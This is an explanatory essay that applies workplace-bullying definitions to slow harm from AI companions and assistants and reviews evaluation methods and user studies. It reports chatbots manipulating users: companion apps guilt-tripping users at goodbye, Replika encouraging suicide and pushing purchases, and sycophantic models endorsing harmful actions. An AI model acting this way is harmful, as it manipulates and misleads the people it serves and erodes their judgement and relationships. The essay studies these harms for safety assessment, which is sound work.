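# Pattern-based definitions of chronic harm: workplace bullying criteria applied to AI companions and assistants

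## Bullying at work as a pattern of acts

Workplace bullying is the repeated mistreatment of a person at work, over months or years, in a situation that the person has trouble stopping or leaving. Researchers call that person the target. Early on, they found bullying hard to define because much of what bullies do is ordinary. People at work joke about each other, leave someone out of a conversation or hand out dull tasks, usually without causing harm. The researchers therefore defined the harm by its pattern: how often the acts occur (repetition), how long they continue (duration), whether they get worse (escalation) and whether an imbalance keeps the target from stopping them (power disparity). Conversational AI raises a similar difficulty, because a person may talk to a chatbot every day for months and come to harm though no single reply looks wrong. This harm would be chronic, meaning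 that it builds up over many exposures, each of which may be harmless alone.

In *Mobbing and Psychological Terror at Workplaces*, Heinz Leymann (1990) described the case of Leif, a skilled and well-paid repairman in a large Norwegian factory. Leif came from Denmark, and his workmates made fun of his accent so often that he became isolated. One day he thumped the table and demanded an end to the jokes. His workmates then joked more and in new ways, and began sending him to machines that needed no repair. Foremen who did not know about the prank saw him turning up for no reason, and he gained a reputation as "The Mad Dane". Management thought he was a poor worker, which he gradually became, and moved him to less skilled work without discussing his problems. He fell ill, took long periods of sick leave and lost the job. He could not find another because his medical history showed in his applications.

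A single joke about an accent or one wasted walk across a factory floor does little harm. Leymann observed that many of these acts "occur fairly often in everyday life" and become injurious when people use them systematically over a long period. Leif's case is a single example chosen to illustrate this, and Leymann admitted that researchers had so far examined the effects only clinically, without statistics. Notelaers, Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018), in *Do Interpersonal Conflict, Aggression and Bullying at the Workplace Overlap?*, cite later longitudinal studies and meta-analyses that found severe harm from bullying.

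### Two definitions

Leymann defined mobbing as hostile and unethical communication that one or more people direct systematically, mainly at one individual. He required the acts to be frequent and prolonged, and he attributed the target's misery to that frequency and duration. In 2011, Einarsen, Hoel, Zapf and Cooper published what is now probably the most widespread definition of workplace bullying in Europe, according to *Levels of workplace bullying and escalation* (2019), a survey of 1,856 Swedish workers. Their definition covers harassing, offending or socially excluding someone, or negatively affecting the person's work, and sets conditions for calling such conduct bullying. The table shows which words in each definition express the four features.

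| Feature | Leymann | Einarsen, Hoel, Zapf and Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "often (almost every day)" | "repeatedly and regularly (e.g. weekly)" |
| Duration | "over a long period (at least for six months)" | "over a period of time (e.g. about six months)" |
| Escalation | no wording | "an escalating process" |
| Power disparity | "becomes the underdog" | "ends up in an inferior position" |

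The gap in the first column reflects a real disagreement. Leymann knew that cases get worse, and described four phases from a first conflict to expulsion from working life, but he left escalation out of his definition. He thought that a person is either a target or not, and that people hardly ever suffer degrees of mobbing. The 2011 definition treats the escalating process itself as bullying. This matters in practice because a definition that fits only the end state identifies people late. *Levels of workplace bullying and escalation* recommends spotting exposure early, arguing that a process that has run too long is almost impossible to reverse.

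Under both definitions, the power disparity can develop during the bullying. Leif's tormentors were workmates with no formal authority over him, and he "became" the weaker party as they grew in number and his reputation sank. Some lists of defining features add a fifth, attributed intent, which is the target's belief that the other side means harm. Notelaers and colleagues report that European definitions leave intent out, while some American ones include it.

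The 2011 definition also explicitly excludes isolated events and conflicts between parties of about equal strength. It excludes isolated events because bullying is harmful through its consequences, which depend on acts accumulating. Notelaers and colleagues contrast this with aggression, which researchers define by the intent to harm, so a single blow is enough. If the acts are mild individually, an observer can learn almost nothing from one of them, and a definition that counted it would classify nearly every employee as a target. However, a single event can have severe consequences, and some specialists would call it bullying for that reason, although the 2011 definition does not.

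Conflicts between equals don't count as bullying because each side can answer the other, and because conflict is sometimes useful. Moderate disagreement about a task can improve a group's decisions, but nobody seems to have recorded a benefit of bullying for its target. Leymann also wanted to exclude temporary conflicts, because he was interested in the point at which a bad situation at work starts to make people ill.

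Notelaers and colleagues examined whether workers themselves experience bullying as different from conflict and aggression. They surveyed 6,175 employees of 19 Belgian organisations about all three and used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers. The best-fitting model had two factors, one combining conflict and aggression and the other containing only bullying. Employees with little exposure saw the three as mostly overlapping, while those with frequent exposure saw them as more distinct, especially bullying. Some of this separation may come from the questionnaires. The conflict and aggression questions shared a source and a set of answer options. The bullying questions came from elsewhere, covered the last six months and included items that already specified repetition, such as "Repeated reminders about your mistakes". Still, the result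 supports treating bullying as distinct from conflict rather than as a severe form of it.

### Companions, assistants and the grading of single replies

A companion AI is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing social or romantic relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates five widely used companion apps, including Replika, and quotes Replika's store description, which offers a "romantic partner or mentor". An assistant AI is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for tasks and advice, and that some also use for emotional support.

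AI companions and assistants are easier to tell apart as products than by how people use them. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it, because assistance and companionship overlap in practice. People often slide from one into the other. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that emotional support is becoming a common by-product of everyday tasks. Around 25% of users in a nationally representative US survey had turned to AI for emotional support, though it makes up only about 3% of interactions on general-purpose platforms. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots are also gaining on role-play platforms as companions. A method for finding slow harm would therefore have to work for both companions and assistants.

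Developers commonly check a model's safety by grading its replies one at a time. They give the model test prompts, and a grader, often another language model, checks each reply against a written policy. The score is the share of replies that pass. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a test, with prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its "harmless response rate" is the share of prompts where the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds) and 99.53% on the company's consumer site. A second set of prompts, all harmless, catches models that refuse too much.

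OpenAI takes a similar approach. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", for which graders check whether company policy disallows the model's response or actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* likewise tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot by checking whether the model produced content that the policies on unhealthy attachment forbid. This test assesses individual outputs, although attachment takes time to form.

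*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) ran long simulated conversations with users at risk of addiction, psychosis or suicide. The model under test saw the whole conversation so far, but the grader saw only one message, one reply and a description of the case. The researchers withheld the earlier turns so that a model's previous replies would not influence the grading of the present one. This is a sound way to learn whether a reply suits a message, but it prevents the grader from seeing harm accumulate across turns.

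In an invented case, a woman who has just moved to a new city tells an assistant that a friend has cancelled dinner. The assistant sympathizes and asks how she is feeling. Two days later she wonders whether to text the friend, and the assistant says there is no rush and she can write when she is ready. The next week her colleagues invite her out, but she is tired. The assistant reassures her that resting is a perfectly good choice and offers to help plan a quiet evening. All three replies pass, because no policy forbids sympathy, patience or support for resting. But the third exchange then recurs, in different words, twice a week for five months, until her colleagues stop inviting her. A grader who reads only one of those replies would miss the pattern, as did the foreman who saw Leif arrive at a working machine.

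### Longer tests, and what they still look for

Developers and researchers know that single replies give limited evidence of how a model behaves, and many now test whole conversations. The two kinds of test give different results. On the benchmark in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' average scores on single requests and on continuing conversations correlated at 0.732, but one model fell from third place to eighth. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users under 1,300 settings. On average, 9.80% of one-turn dialogues and 28.14% of seven-turn dialogues were unsafe. In 83.58% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, the first failure came after the first turn.

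These figures are better evidence for longer tests than for build-up, because seven turns give a model seven chances to fail. If each of the ten models had failed at its own one-turn rate, independently at every turn, about 44% of the long dialogues would have contained a failure, which is more than Liao and colleagues observed. Their judge also assesses particular replies. It marks a dialogue unsafe if the model clearly exhibits the harmful behaviour under test, and it cites the turns where this happened, but the tired woman's conversations contain no such turn.

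The laboratories' longer tests have a related limit. In Anthropic's version, a second model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation toward a harmful outcome, and the score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it has a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. That comes closer to assessing a trajectory, the whole sequence of one user's exchanges with a system, but the signals concern what the user may be about to do. The woman in the example isn't trying to steer the conversation or planning to do anything.

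Searching for hostile language would not help much either, since harmful outcomes often emerge without it, as *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) points out. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the bullying researchers' reasoning. It argues that one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign, while repeated or escalating ones may not be. Its detector therefore flags eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the model's own sake, without classifying any reply as harmful, and leaves the pattern for a later step. In 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked chats, the flags clustered. After a reply that pleaded with the user to stay, the next reply did the same about seven times as often as the overall rate would predict. A few conversations full of such pleas could produce that figure without any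 worsening over time. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues warn that a single flag is not evidence of harm, and that someone still has to establish which patterns predict bad outcomes for users.

### Harm without a harmful event

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) base a general criticism of risk assessment on this gap. They use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis, set out in October 2026, holds that assessors underestimate such harms because they focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use.

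Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms escape attention. A gradual loss of confidence or of interest in other people can't be captured in a screenshot and put in a report, as a dangerous answer can. Causes are hard to separate, because a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonelier because of it, may be using it because they are lonely, or both. Measuring slow harms also requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a period, which a test of outputs mostly avoids. The parallel with social media supports the first step of the argument well enough, since every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays persistently narrow. It does not show that chatbots have the same effects, and they do not say that it does.

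Li and colleagues also caution that repetition helps people learn and that advice is supposed to change what people do. The evidence on users is mixed. They cite a three-week study in which sycophantic AI, meaning AI that agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. They also cite a four-week trial that found no significant effects of the chatbot conditions it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse in that trial, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so the extra use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar split, with some studies linking heavy companion use to loneliness and dependence, others finding that chatbots reduced loneliness, and others finding no measurable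 effect. An assessor therefore has to name an adverse outcome and connect it to the use, because long or frequent conversations do not establish harm by themselves.

The workplace definitions already contain part of this caution. Leymann counted hostile acts rather than time spent together, and Leif's colleagues also saw each other every day. Applying the definitions to chatbots requires deciding which replies count as negative acts, the single behaviours that can form a harmful pattern if they recur. This is difficult when the user likes the replies. Leif wanted the jokes to stop, but the woman in the example keeps asking for reassurance, and the same five months of replies might have been good for her if she were recovering from an illness. No published instrument appears to apply all four criteria (repetition, duration, escalation and power disparity) to chatbots, and it is unclear whether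 they can distinguish harmful use from use that is merely frequent.

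## What counts as a harmful act

To find a pattern, researchers need acts they can count. For workplace bullying, they usually take these from the Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised (NAQ-R), a 22-item survey. Each item describes one negative act, and workers report how often they experienced it in the last six months. *Measuring bullying at work with the short-negative acts questionnaire* (Notelaers, Van der Heijden and colleagues, 2018) sorts the items into 12 about the person (including social isolation), seven about the work and three about physical intimidation. Two of the work-related items are "excessive monitoring of work" and "being given tasks with unreasonable deadlines".

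The NAQ-R items don't use the word "bullying". Researchers using this approach, called the behavioural experience method, ask workers about specific acts, regardless of what the workers would call them. In the alternative, the self-labelling method, researchers ask people whether someone has bullied them. Notelaers and colleagues point out that people differ in how much they tolerate before they call themselves victims, and that a "yes" doesn't show what happened. The two methods still agree fairly well. The Bergen Bullying Research Group's *NAQ validated in new paper* describes an analysis of 5,288 UK employees in which NAQ-R scores correlated highly with people's own view of whether they were victims. Targets also scored higher than other employees on all 22 items.

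The questionnaire's items avoid the word "bullying" but still depend on the worker's judgement that something was wrong. For example, every manager monitors work to some extent, so the item on monitoring covers only "excessive" monitoring, and the worker decides what is excessive. A chatbot version can't rely on the user's judgement in this way, because a user who enjoys reassurance is unlikely to report that the chatbot gives too much of it.

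The three items on physical intimidation fit poorly with the rest. In some studies they had low factor loadings, meaning that answers to them had little in common with answers to the other items. Targets of either bullying or physical aggression rarely reported the other. Acts serious enough to harm someone when done once therefore seem to be a separate problem, and a list for chatbots should probably keep them apart from mild acts that do harm only when repeated.

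### Three lists of chatbot behaviour

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew up a large early list of harmful AI behaviours from users' own screenshots. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the main Reddit forum for Replika users. Software extracted the text from the screenshots, which gave 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts by hand and identified 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. GPT-4o then coded the rest.

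Harmful behaviour appeared in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%). Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, and the most common behaviour in that category was sexual misconduct (1,678 cases). Relational transgressions, which cover disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity, made up 25.9%. False information accounted for 18.7%, verbal abuse and hate for 9.4%, substance abuse and self-harm for 7.4%, and privacy violations for 4.1%.

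These figures do not show how often Replika behaved harmfully in ordinary use, because people post screenshots of funny, touching or alarming exchanges and rarely of bland ones. GPT-4o probably also flagged harm more readily than the researchers did, since they found it in only 454 (22.7%) of the excerpts they coded themselves. The data contain about three and a half excerpts per user, too few to show what any one person experienced from week to week.

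Much of the material is now dated. Replika at the time called a user a failure, and when another user mentioned that a daughter had been bullied, it replied that it was Monday. In response to complaints about unwanted sexual advances, the company shut down erotic roleplay in early 2023, though it restored the feature for selected users a month later. The list is still useful because its acts range from the grave to the trivial. When a user announced a plan to die the next day, Replika advised doing it mindfully. That reply is harmful even if it occurs only once, and waiting for a pattern would be dangerous. Replika also told someone to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me", which is silly as a single remark but could become pressure if repeated every afternoon.

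Later research has looked at subtler behaviour. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and more often in long ones. For the main audit, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

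On five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In other replies, the companion implied that it would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described holding the user back by force.

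De Freitas and colleagues then tested experimentally whether such replies keep users in the conversation. In the experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. On average, those who received a plain farewell sent 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. Those whose companion said it wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The other four tactics tested had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not contribute significantly.

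A single "You're leaving already?" is harmless, since a friend might say it at the end of any party. Hearing it repeatedly could make leaving a little harder each time. If the rate found on PolyBuzz held in longer relationships, someone who said goodbye once a day would receive about four manipulative replies a week. Nobody knows whether it does, because the audit used a new account or a new conversation for each goodbye.

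Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, labelled both sides of the conversation. Their AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy puts every user message into one of five states. One is distress with an outside cause, as in "My boss keeps dumping all the extra work on my desk." The others are distress from within, a request for help with a personal problem, the expression of a significant belief, and messages that show no vulnerability. Every reply goes into one of seven types. They applied the scheme to about 47,000 turns from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, using Gemini to assign the labels. The replies divided as follows:

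| Type of reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Other, mainly small talk, roleplay and tasks | 45.7% |
| Follow-up question | 18.2% |
| Practical support or advice | 15.2% |
| Emotional validation | 10.6% |
| Relational caring ("I am right beside you") | 6.3% |
| Boundary, pushback or referral | 2.1% |
| Agreement with a belief | 1.9% |

The last two shares are too low, because Gemini missed more than half of the cases that human coders put in those groups.

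None of the seven types is harmful by definition. The scheme is useful for slow harm because it shows what a chatbot leaves out. For four weeks, 110 people talked weekly with GPT-4.1, which remembered earlier sessions. When users expressed distress that came from within, the estimated probability that it would ask a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. It set boundaries and referred users to outside help more often, while real pushback hardly increased. Lists of workplace bullying behaviour also include failures to act. WorkSafe WA's *Workplace bullying overview*, guidance from Western Australia's safety regulator, lists "not providing needed information or support" as an example of bullying.

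Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as the type of reply that best keeps users thinking a problem through instead of brooding on it, but they didn't measure how the users fared, so it is unclear whether the missing questions did any harm. A chatbot that remembers three earlier conversations may also have less to ask.

None of the three studies sorts behaviours by whether one instance is enough, so the last two columns below are inferences from their definitions and examples.

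| Behaviour | Study | Harmful alone? | Possible harm if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No pattern needed |
| Sexual advances after a refusal | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No pattern needed |
| Insulting the user | Zhang and colleagues | Sometimes | Loss of self-esteem |
| Asking for more of the user's time or money | Zhang and colleagues | Rarely | Pressure, spending, neglect of others |
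| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | De Freitas and colleagues | No | Difficulty ending conversations |
| Describing force to keep the user from leaving | De Freitas and colleagues | Sometimes | Fear or resignation |
| Validating feelings | Chu and colleagues | No | Crowding out of advice and challenge |
| Agreeing with a belief | Chu and colleagues | Depends on the belief | Growing certainty |
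| Asking nothing when the user is distressed | Chu and colleagues | Rarely | Problems stay unexamined |

### Sycophancy

Of the behaviours in the table, validation and agreement look least like bullying, but researchers have tested their effects on people more carefully than those of most others. Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study a broader kind that they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still affirms their actions.

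In a comparison of 11 models with human advisers, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only cases in which the forum had decided against the person asking, yet the models sided with that person 51% of the time. In another set, made up of harmful actions such as lying about a late document and forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed 47%. The models included GPT-4o and others of its time, so these rates may not describe current products. Experiments on readers should stay relevant longer, since they test how flattering text affects people, whichever system wrote it.

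In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic model and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which involved 1,605 people and invented conflicts. Telling readers that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

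The experiments have two weaknesses. The title's claim about dependence is based on what people said about returning, and nobody tracked whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also compared praise with criticism and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so.

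Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model and used a second pass to remove any validating language from its replies. In their longest study, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model in 12 sessions over three weeks, or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group was 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people and their mood was no worse.

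These effects are small, and the choice of topics made them easier to find, because each topic involved something unwise the user had done or was considering. The shift in where people turned for advice appeared early and then persisted, which suggests a lasting effect more than a growing one. Only people's feeling that the AI understood them increased over the three weeks, and it did so even though the model kept no memory between sessions.

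In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users who had one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more than users who had a neutral conversation. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes, but it strengthens the suspicion that their criticizing model caused part of the effect they found. A reply that approves a forged signature is harmful by itself, but an ordinary sycophantic reply, such as telling someone that their irritation with a sister is understandable, has at most a slight effect and belongs among the acts that matter through repetition.

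### Harm that the user welcomes

Unlike workers who are bullied, many users of sycophantic chatbots want the behavior to continue. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabeled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. This group tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

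This difference matters more for some behaviours than for others. When Replika acted out grabbing and kissing a user, the user typed "STOP", so the transcript contains a complaint. A goodbye is weaker evidence, but it does show that the user wants to leave. In the farewell experiment, De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply, and about three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Validation is the difficult case because the user neither objects to it nor tries to get away from it.

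There is a good case for leaving the judgement to the user. People usually know more about their own lives than a researcher who reads their transcripts, and an outsider who calls a pleasant conversation harmful needs a reason. AI companions also have benefits. Zhang and colleagues, who study harm, cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness, eased distress and encouraged self-reflection. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions relieve loneliness because users feel heard. The measured harm from sycophancy is about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Someone might reasonably accept slightly less enjoyable evenings with friends in return for a sympathetic listener at two in the morning. Their friends may even be poor listeners, and they may now see this more clearly.

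However, this argument assumes that users know what they are getting, and often they don't. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Users who receive comfort have no complaint if they wanted it, but if they wanted an honest opinion, they have lost something and will find it hard to notice. Slow effects are also hard to notice, because users can't compare themselves with the people they would have been without the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives some reason for concern about such effects.

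*Living with AI Companions* links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with other people. The finding comes from a survey of chatbot users, 439 of whom completed the follow-up. The study is observational, so users may have withdrawn from other people before the companionship began.

An outsider can judge without a complaint but needs a standard that comes from the user. One option, which none of these studies proposes, is to count a welcome reply as a negative act only if it works against something the user has said they want, or if the user has mistaken it for something else, such as an impartial opinion. For example, if the woman who kept declining invitations in her new city had told the assistant in the first week that she hoped to make friends, each later reply in favour of staying in would count, however much she liked it. The same replies would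 not count if she had said she wanted a quiet year alone. If a user's aim changes, the count should change too. However, many users never state an aim, and an assessor who guesses one is again substituting their own judgement for the user's.

### Ordinary management and ordinary requests

Researchers have had a similar argument about the work-related items in the NAQ-R. Notelaers and colleagues report that Fevre and co-authors (2010) and Ólafsson and Jóhannsdóttir (2004) doubted that close monitoring and tight deadlines are bullying, and saw them as part of the managerial prerogative, meaning what a manager is entitled to do. Managers sometimes have to reassign work, go back on a promise or check someone's work closely. Beale and Hoel answered in 2011 that these practices can be bullying when a manager uses them excessively or for personal gain, particularly alongside other bullying behaviour.

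Some data support the critics. In a 2003 study that used a common rule for identifying targets, half of the targets reported only work-related acts, and some of those acts did little to distinguish targets from other workers. Some of these people may only have had demanding bosses. But a demanding boss and a bully can set the same deadline, so removing unrealistic deadlines from the list of harmful acts would also exclude real cases. WorkSafe WA keeps "setting unrealistic deadlines" on its list. Beale and Hoel's answer seems better because it keeps the act on the list and looks at the circumstances.

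The corresponding defence for a chatbot is that it did what the user asked. This defence is stronger than the manager's in one respect, because the user who may be harmed gave the instruction, whereas a worker who suffers under a deadline did not set it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that users push AI systems toward validation in real conversations.

However, a user's request does not excuse everything an AI does. Zhang and colleagues describe four roles an AI can play in a harmful exchange. It is a perpetrator if it starts and carries out the harmful behaviour, and an instigator if it starts the behaviour and encourages the user to join in. If the user starts it, the AI is a facilitator if it helps and an enabler if it approves or does not object. When one user wanted to drink excessively, Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help, and although the user's wish explains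 that reply, it does not make it safer.

For milder acts, Beale and Hoel's conditions transfer fairly well. Imagine a man who asks his AI companion to play a jealous girlfriend and enjoys the game for a week. Three months later, he has stopped mentioning his sister because the character sulked whenever he did. He asked for jealousy, but it is doubtful that a request made for fun covers this later effect. Who gains from the act also matters. Replika encouraged users to buy virtual outfits and paid upgrades, and a character who sulks until the user pays serves the company's interests more than the user's game.

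The existing lists differ on such cases. Zhang and colleagues counted roleplay, which contained most of the physical aggression they found. Chu and colleagues removed conversations in which the user was narrating a story or playing a fictional character, because these don't show how a chatbot responds to sincere distress. The jealous girlfriend might count in the first study but be excluded from the second. The defence also doesn't apply to much ordinary sycophancy, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users who had only asked for advice.

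### Intent

The regulator WorkSafe WA defines unreasonable behaviour "by the effect of the behaviour, not the intent", on the grounds that the risk is the same whether or not the person meant harm or recognized that they could cause it. The behaviour must still be unreasonable, so a worker's distress alone does not turn a fair deadline into bullying. Some American definitions of bullying do include intent.

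An effect-based definition suits chatbots because negative acts can be counted without deciding whether a language model can intend anything. People easily attribute intentions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which viewers watched simple shapes move and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent language invites such readings even more strongly. Freire and colleagues accept that describing a system as if it had goals can help predict its behaviour, but they treat whether it really has intentions as a separate question.

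Attributed intent still applies to chatbots, because it is a belief that the user holds. One Replika user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it." The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas on the goodbye research, reports that users who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Suspicion seems to protect them, but people who call a sycophantic model honest don't have it. A definition that required attributed intent would therefore miss flattery that users trust, even though it would cover clumsy pleas to stay at the end of a chat.

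Asking about the developer's intent is more realistic than asking about the model's. Developers commonly train models on user approval, using people's ratings to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. People rate sycophantic replies higher, so this training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company chose flattery. Cheng and colleagues think it probably already has. Manipulative farewells look more deliberate, because most of the companies behind them earn more when users stay longer, and the one wellness app in the audit didn't use them. But one app is a small comparison group, and an audit of replies can't establish whether staff designed the tactics or the models learned them in training.

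A developer is therefore best judged by what it knew about the harm and what it did in response. Workplace law already treats employers somewhat like this. In Western Australia, businesses must manage the risk of bullying, including unintentional bullying. A developer that reads the experiments on sycophancy and still trains for approval alone can't call the result an accident, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone.

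## Repetition and duration

Besides listing negative acts, a definition of bullying must specify how often they have to happen and for how long. Leymann's criterion is the best known, and he gave two versions of it. In 1990 he required acts that happen almost every day for at least six months, citing investigations at a large Swedish iron and steel plant. Leymann (1996), in *El Contenido y Desarrollo del Mobbing en el Trabajo*, the Spanish translation of an English article, gave a statistical definition that lowered the frequency to at least once a week, still for at least six months. The same article still describes mobbing as happening almost daily, so he probably meant once a week as the minimum frequency a survey should count.

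Leymann thought that only frequency and duration separate mobbing from ordinary conflict, so his thresholds for them determine who counts as a target. Other researchers have disputed both thresholds.

### One, two or three acts a week

Leymann's rule requires only one negative act a week. *Levels of workplace bullying and escalation* recounts that Mikkelsen and Einarsen objected in 2001 that the number of workers the rule classified as bullied differed too much from the number who called themselves bullied. They proposed at least two acts a week. Agervold argued in 2007 that Leymann's rule could overestimate how common bullying is, and preferred three.

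A recent survey illustrates the problem they were trying to fix. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Workplace Bullying and Perceived Helpfulness of Psychosocial Support Among Korean Nurses*, gave the NAQ-R to 306 nurses recruited online. They used the two-act rule, which classified 77 nurses (25.2%) as exposed to bullying. But 29.4% reported an unmanageable workload at least once a week, and Leymann's rule would have counted all of them as targets on that answer alone. At least 13 of these nurses reported no second act that often. Some of them may have had a bullying manager, but a short-staffed hospital can also overload a whole ward without any bullying.

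Requiring more acts excludes people who suffer one act relentlessly. If a woman's colleagues refuse to speak to her every day for a year but do nothing else on the list, she is a target under Leymann's rule but not under the other two. Slow harm from a chatbot may often take this form. The assistant that kept endorsing quiet evenings at home was repeating a single act, so a two-act rule would not count it, no matter how many months it continued.

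Mikkelsen and Einarsen's reason for requiring a second act also applies poorly to AI companions and assistants. They wanted the rule to agree better with workers' own views of whether they were bullied. A rule adjusted to match the views of users who welcome flattery would classify almost none of it as harmful, even if it harmed them.

Researchers have never agreed on a single standard for repetition and duration. *Measuring workplace bullying* (Cowie, Naylor and colleagues, 2002) found that some studies counted acts that happened "now and then" in the last six months, while another asked about persistent behaviour over the past year. *Effects of adverse social behaviour at the workplace on subsequent mental distress*, a Norwegian study, counted people who reported bullying weekly or monthly. Leymann's weekly threshold is still in use, for example in *Workplace bullying in a German representative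 sample of employees*.

### Where the six months came from

Leymann described the research behind his definition as medical, and its basic question as how intense mobbing must be to cause psychological or psychosomatic illness. This explains why he set a minimum duration, but not why he chose six months. He didn't accompany the definition with a comparison of people mobbed for different lengths of time, such as three, six and nine months, so six months looks more like a convention than a measured threshold.

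The six-month minimum has nonetheless been influential. *Legal Definitions of Workplace Bullying from Around the World*, a compilation covering 30 governments, lists it as the threshold for mobbing in Italy. European researchers have been more flexible. Einarsen, Hoel, Zapf and Cooper softened the figure to "about six months", and in 2011 they suggested that systematic exposure over time should count as bullying at any duration, and as severe bullying once it has lasted six months.

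Other researchers have dropped the minimum period. *Psychological Contract Violation or Basic Need Frustration* surveyed workers about nine negative acts without specifying a time frame, and cites critics who see little evidence for requiring six months. In one study it cites, levels of the stress hormone cortisol in workers' saliva were associated with how often they were bullied but not with how long the bullying had lasted. In another, professionals interviewed thought six months was too long and said that targets showed serious stress reactions within as little as a month. Neither result is decisive, since cortisol is only one sign of stress and the interviews recorded opinions, but they suggest that an assessor who waits six months will often be late.

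Most surveys also provide little information about duration. NAQ-R respondents report how often each act happened in the last six months, so a worker whose troubles began ten weeks ago can truthfully answer "weekly". A study that classifies this person as bullied "for six months" has measured only repetition within that period. Conversation logs carry dates, so they would show when an act first appeared and whether it stopped.

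### Does weekly bullying predict depression?

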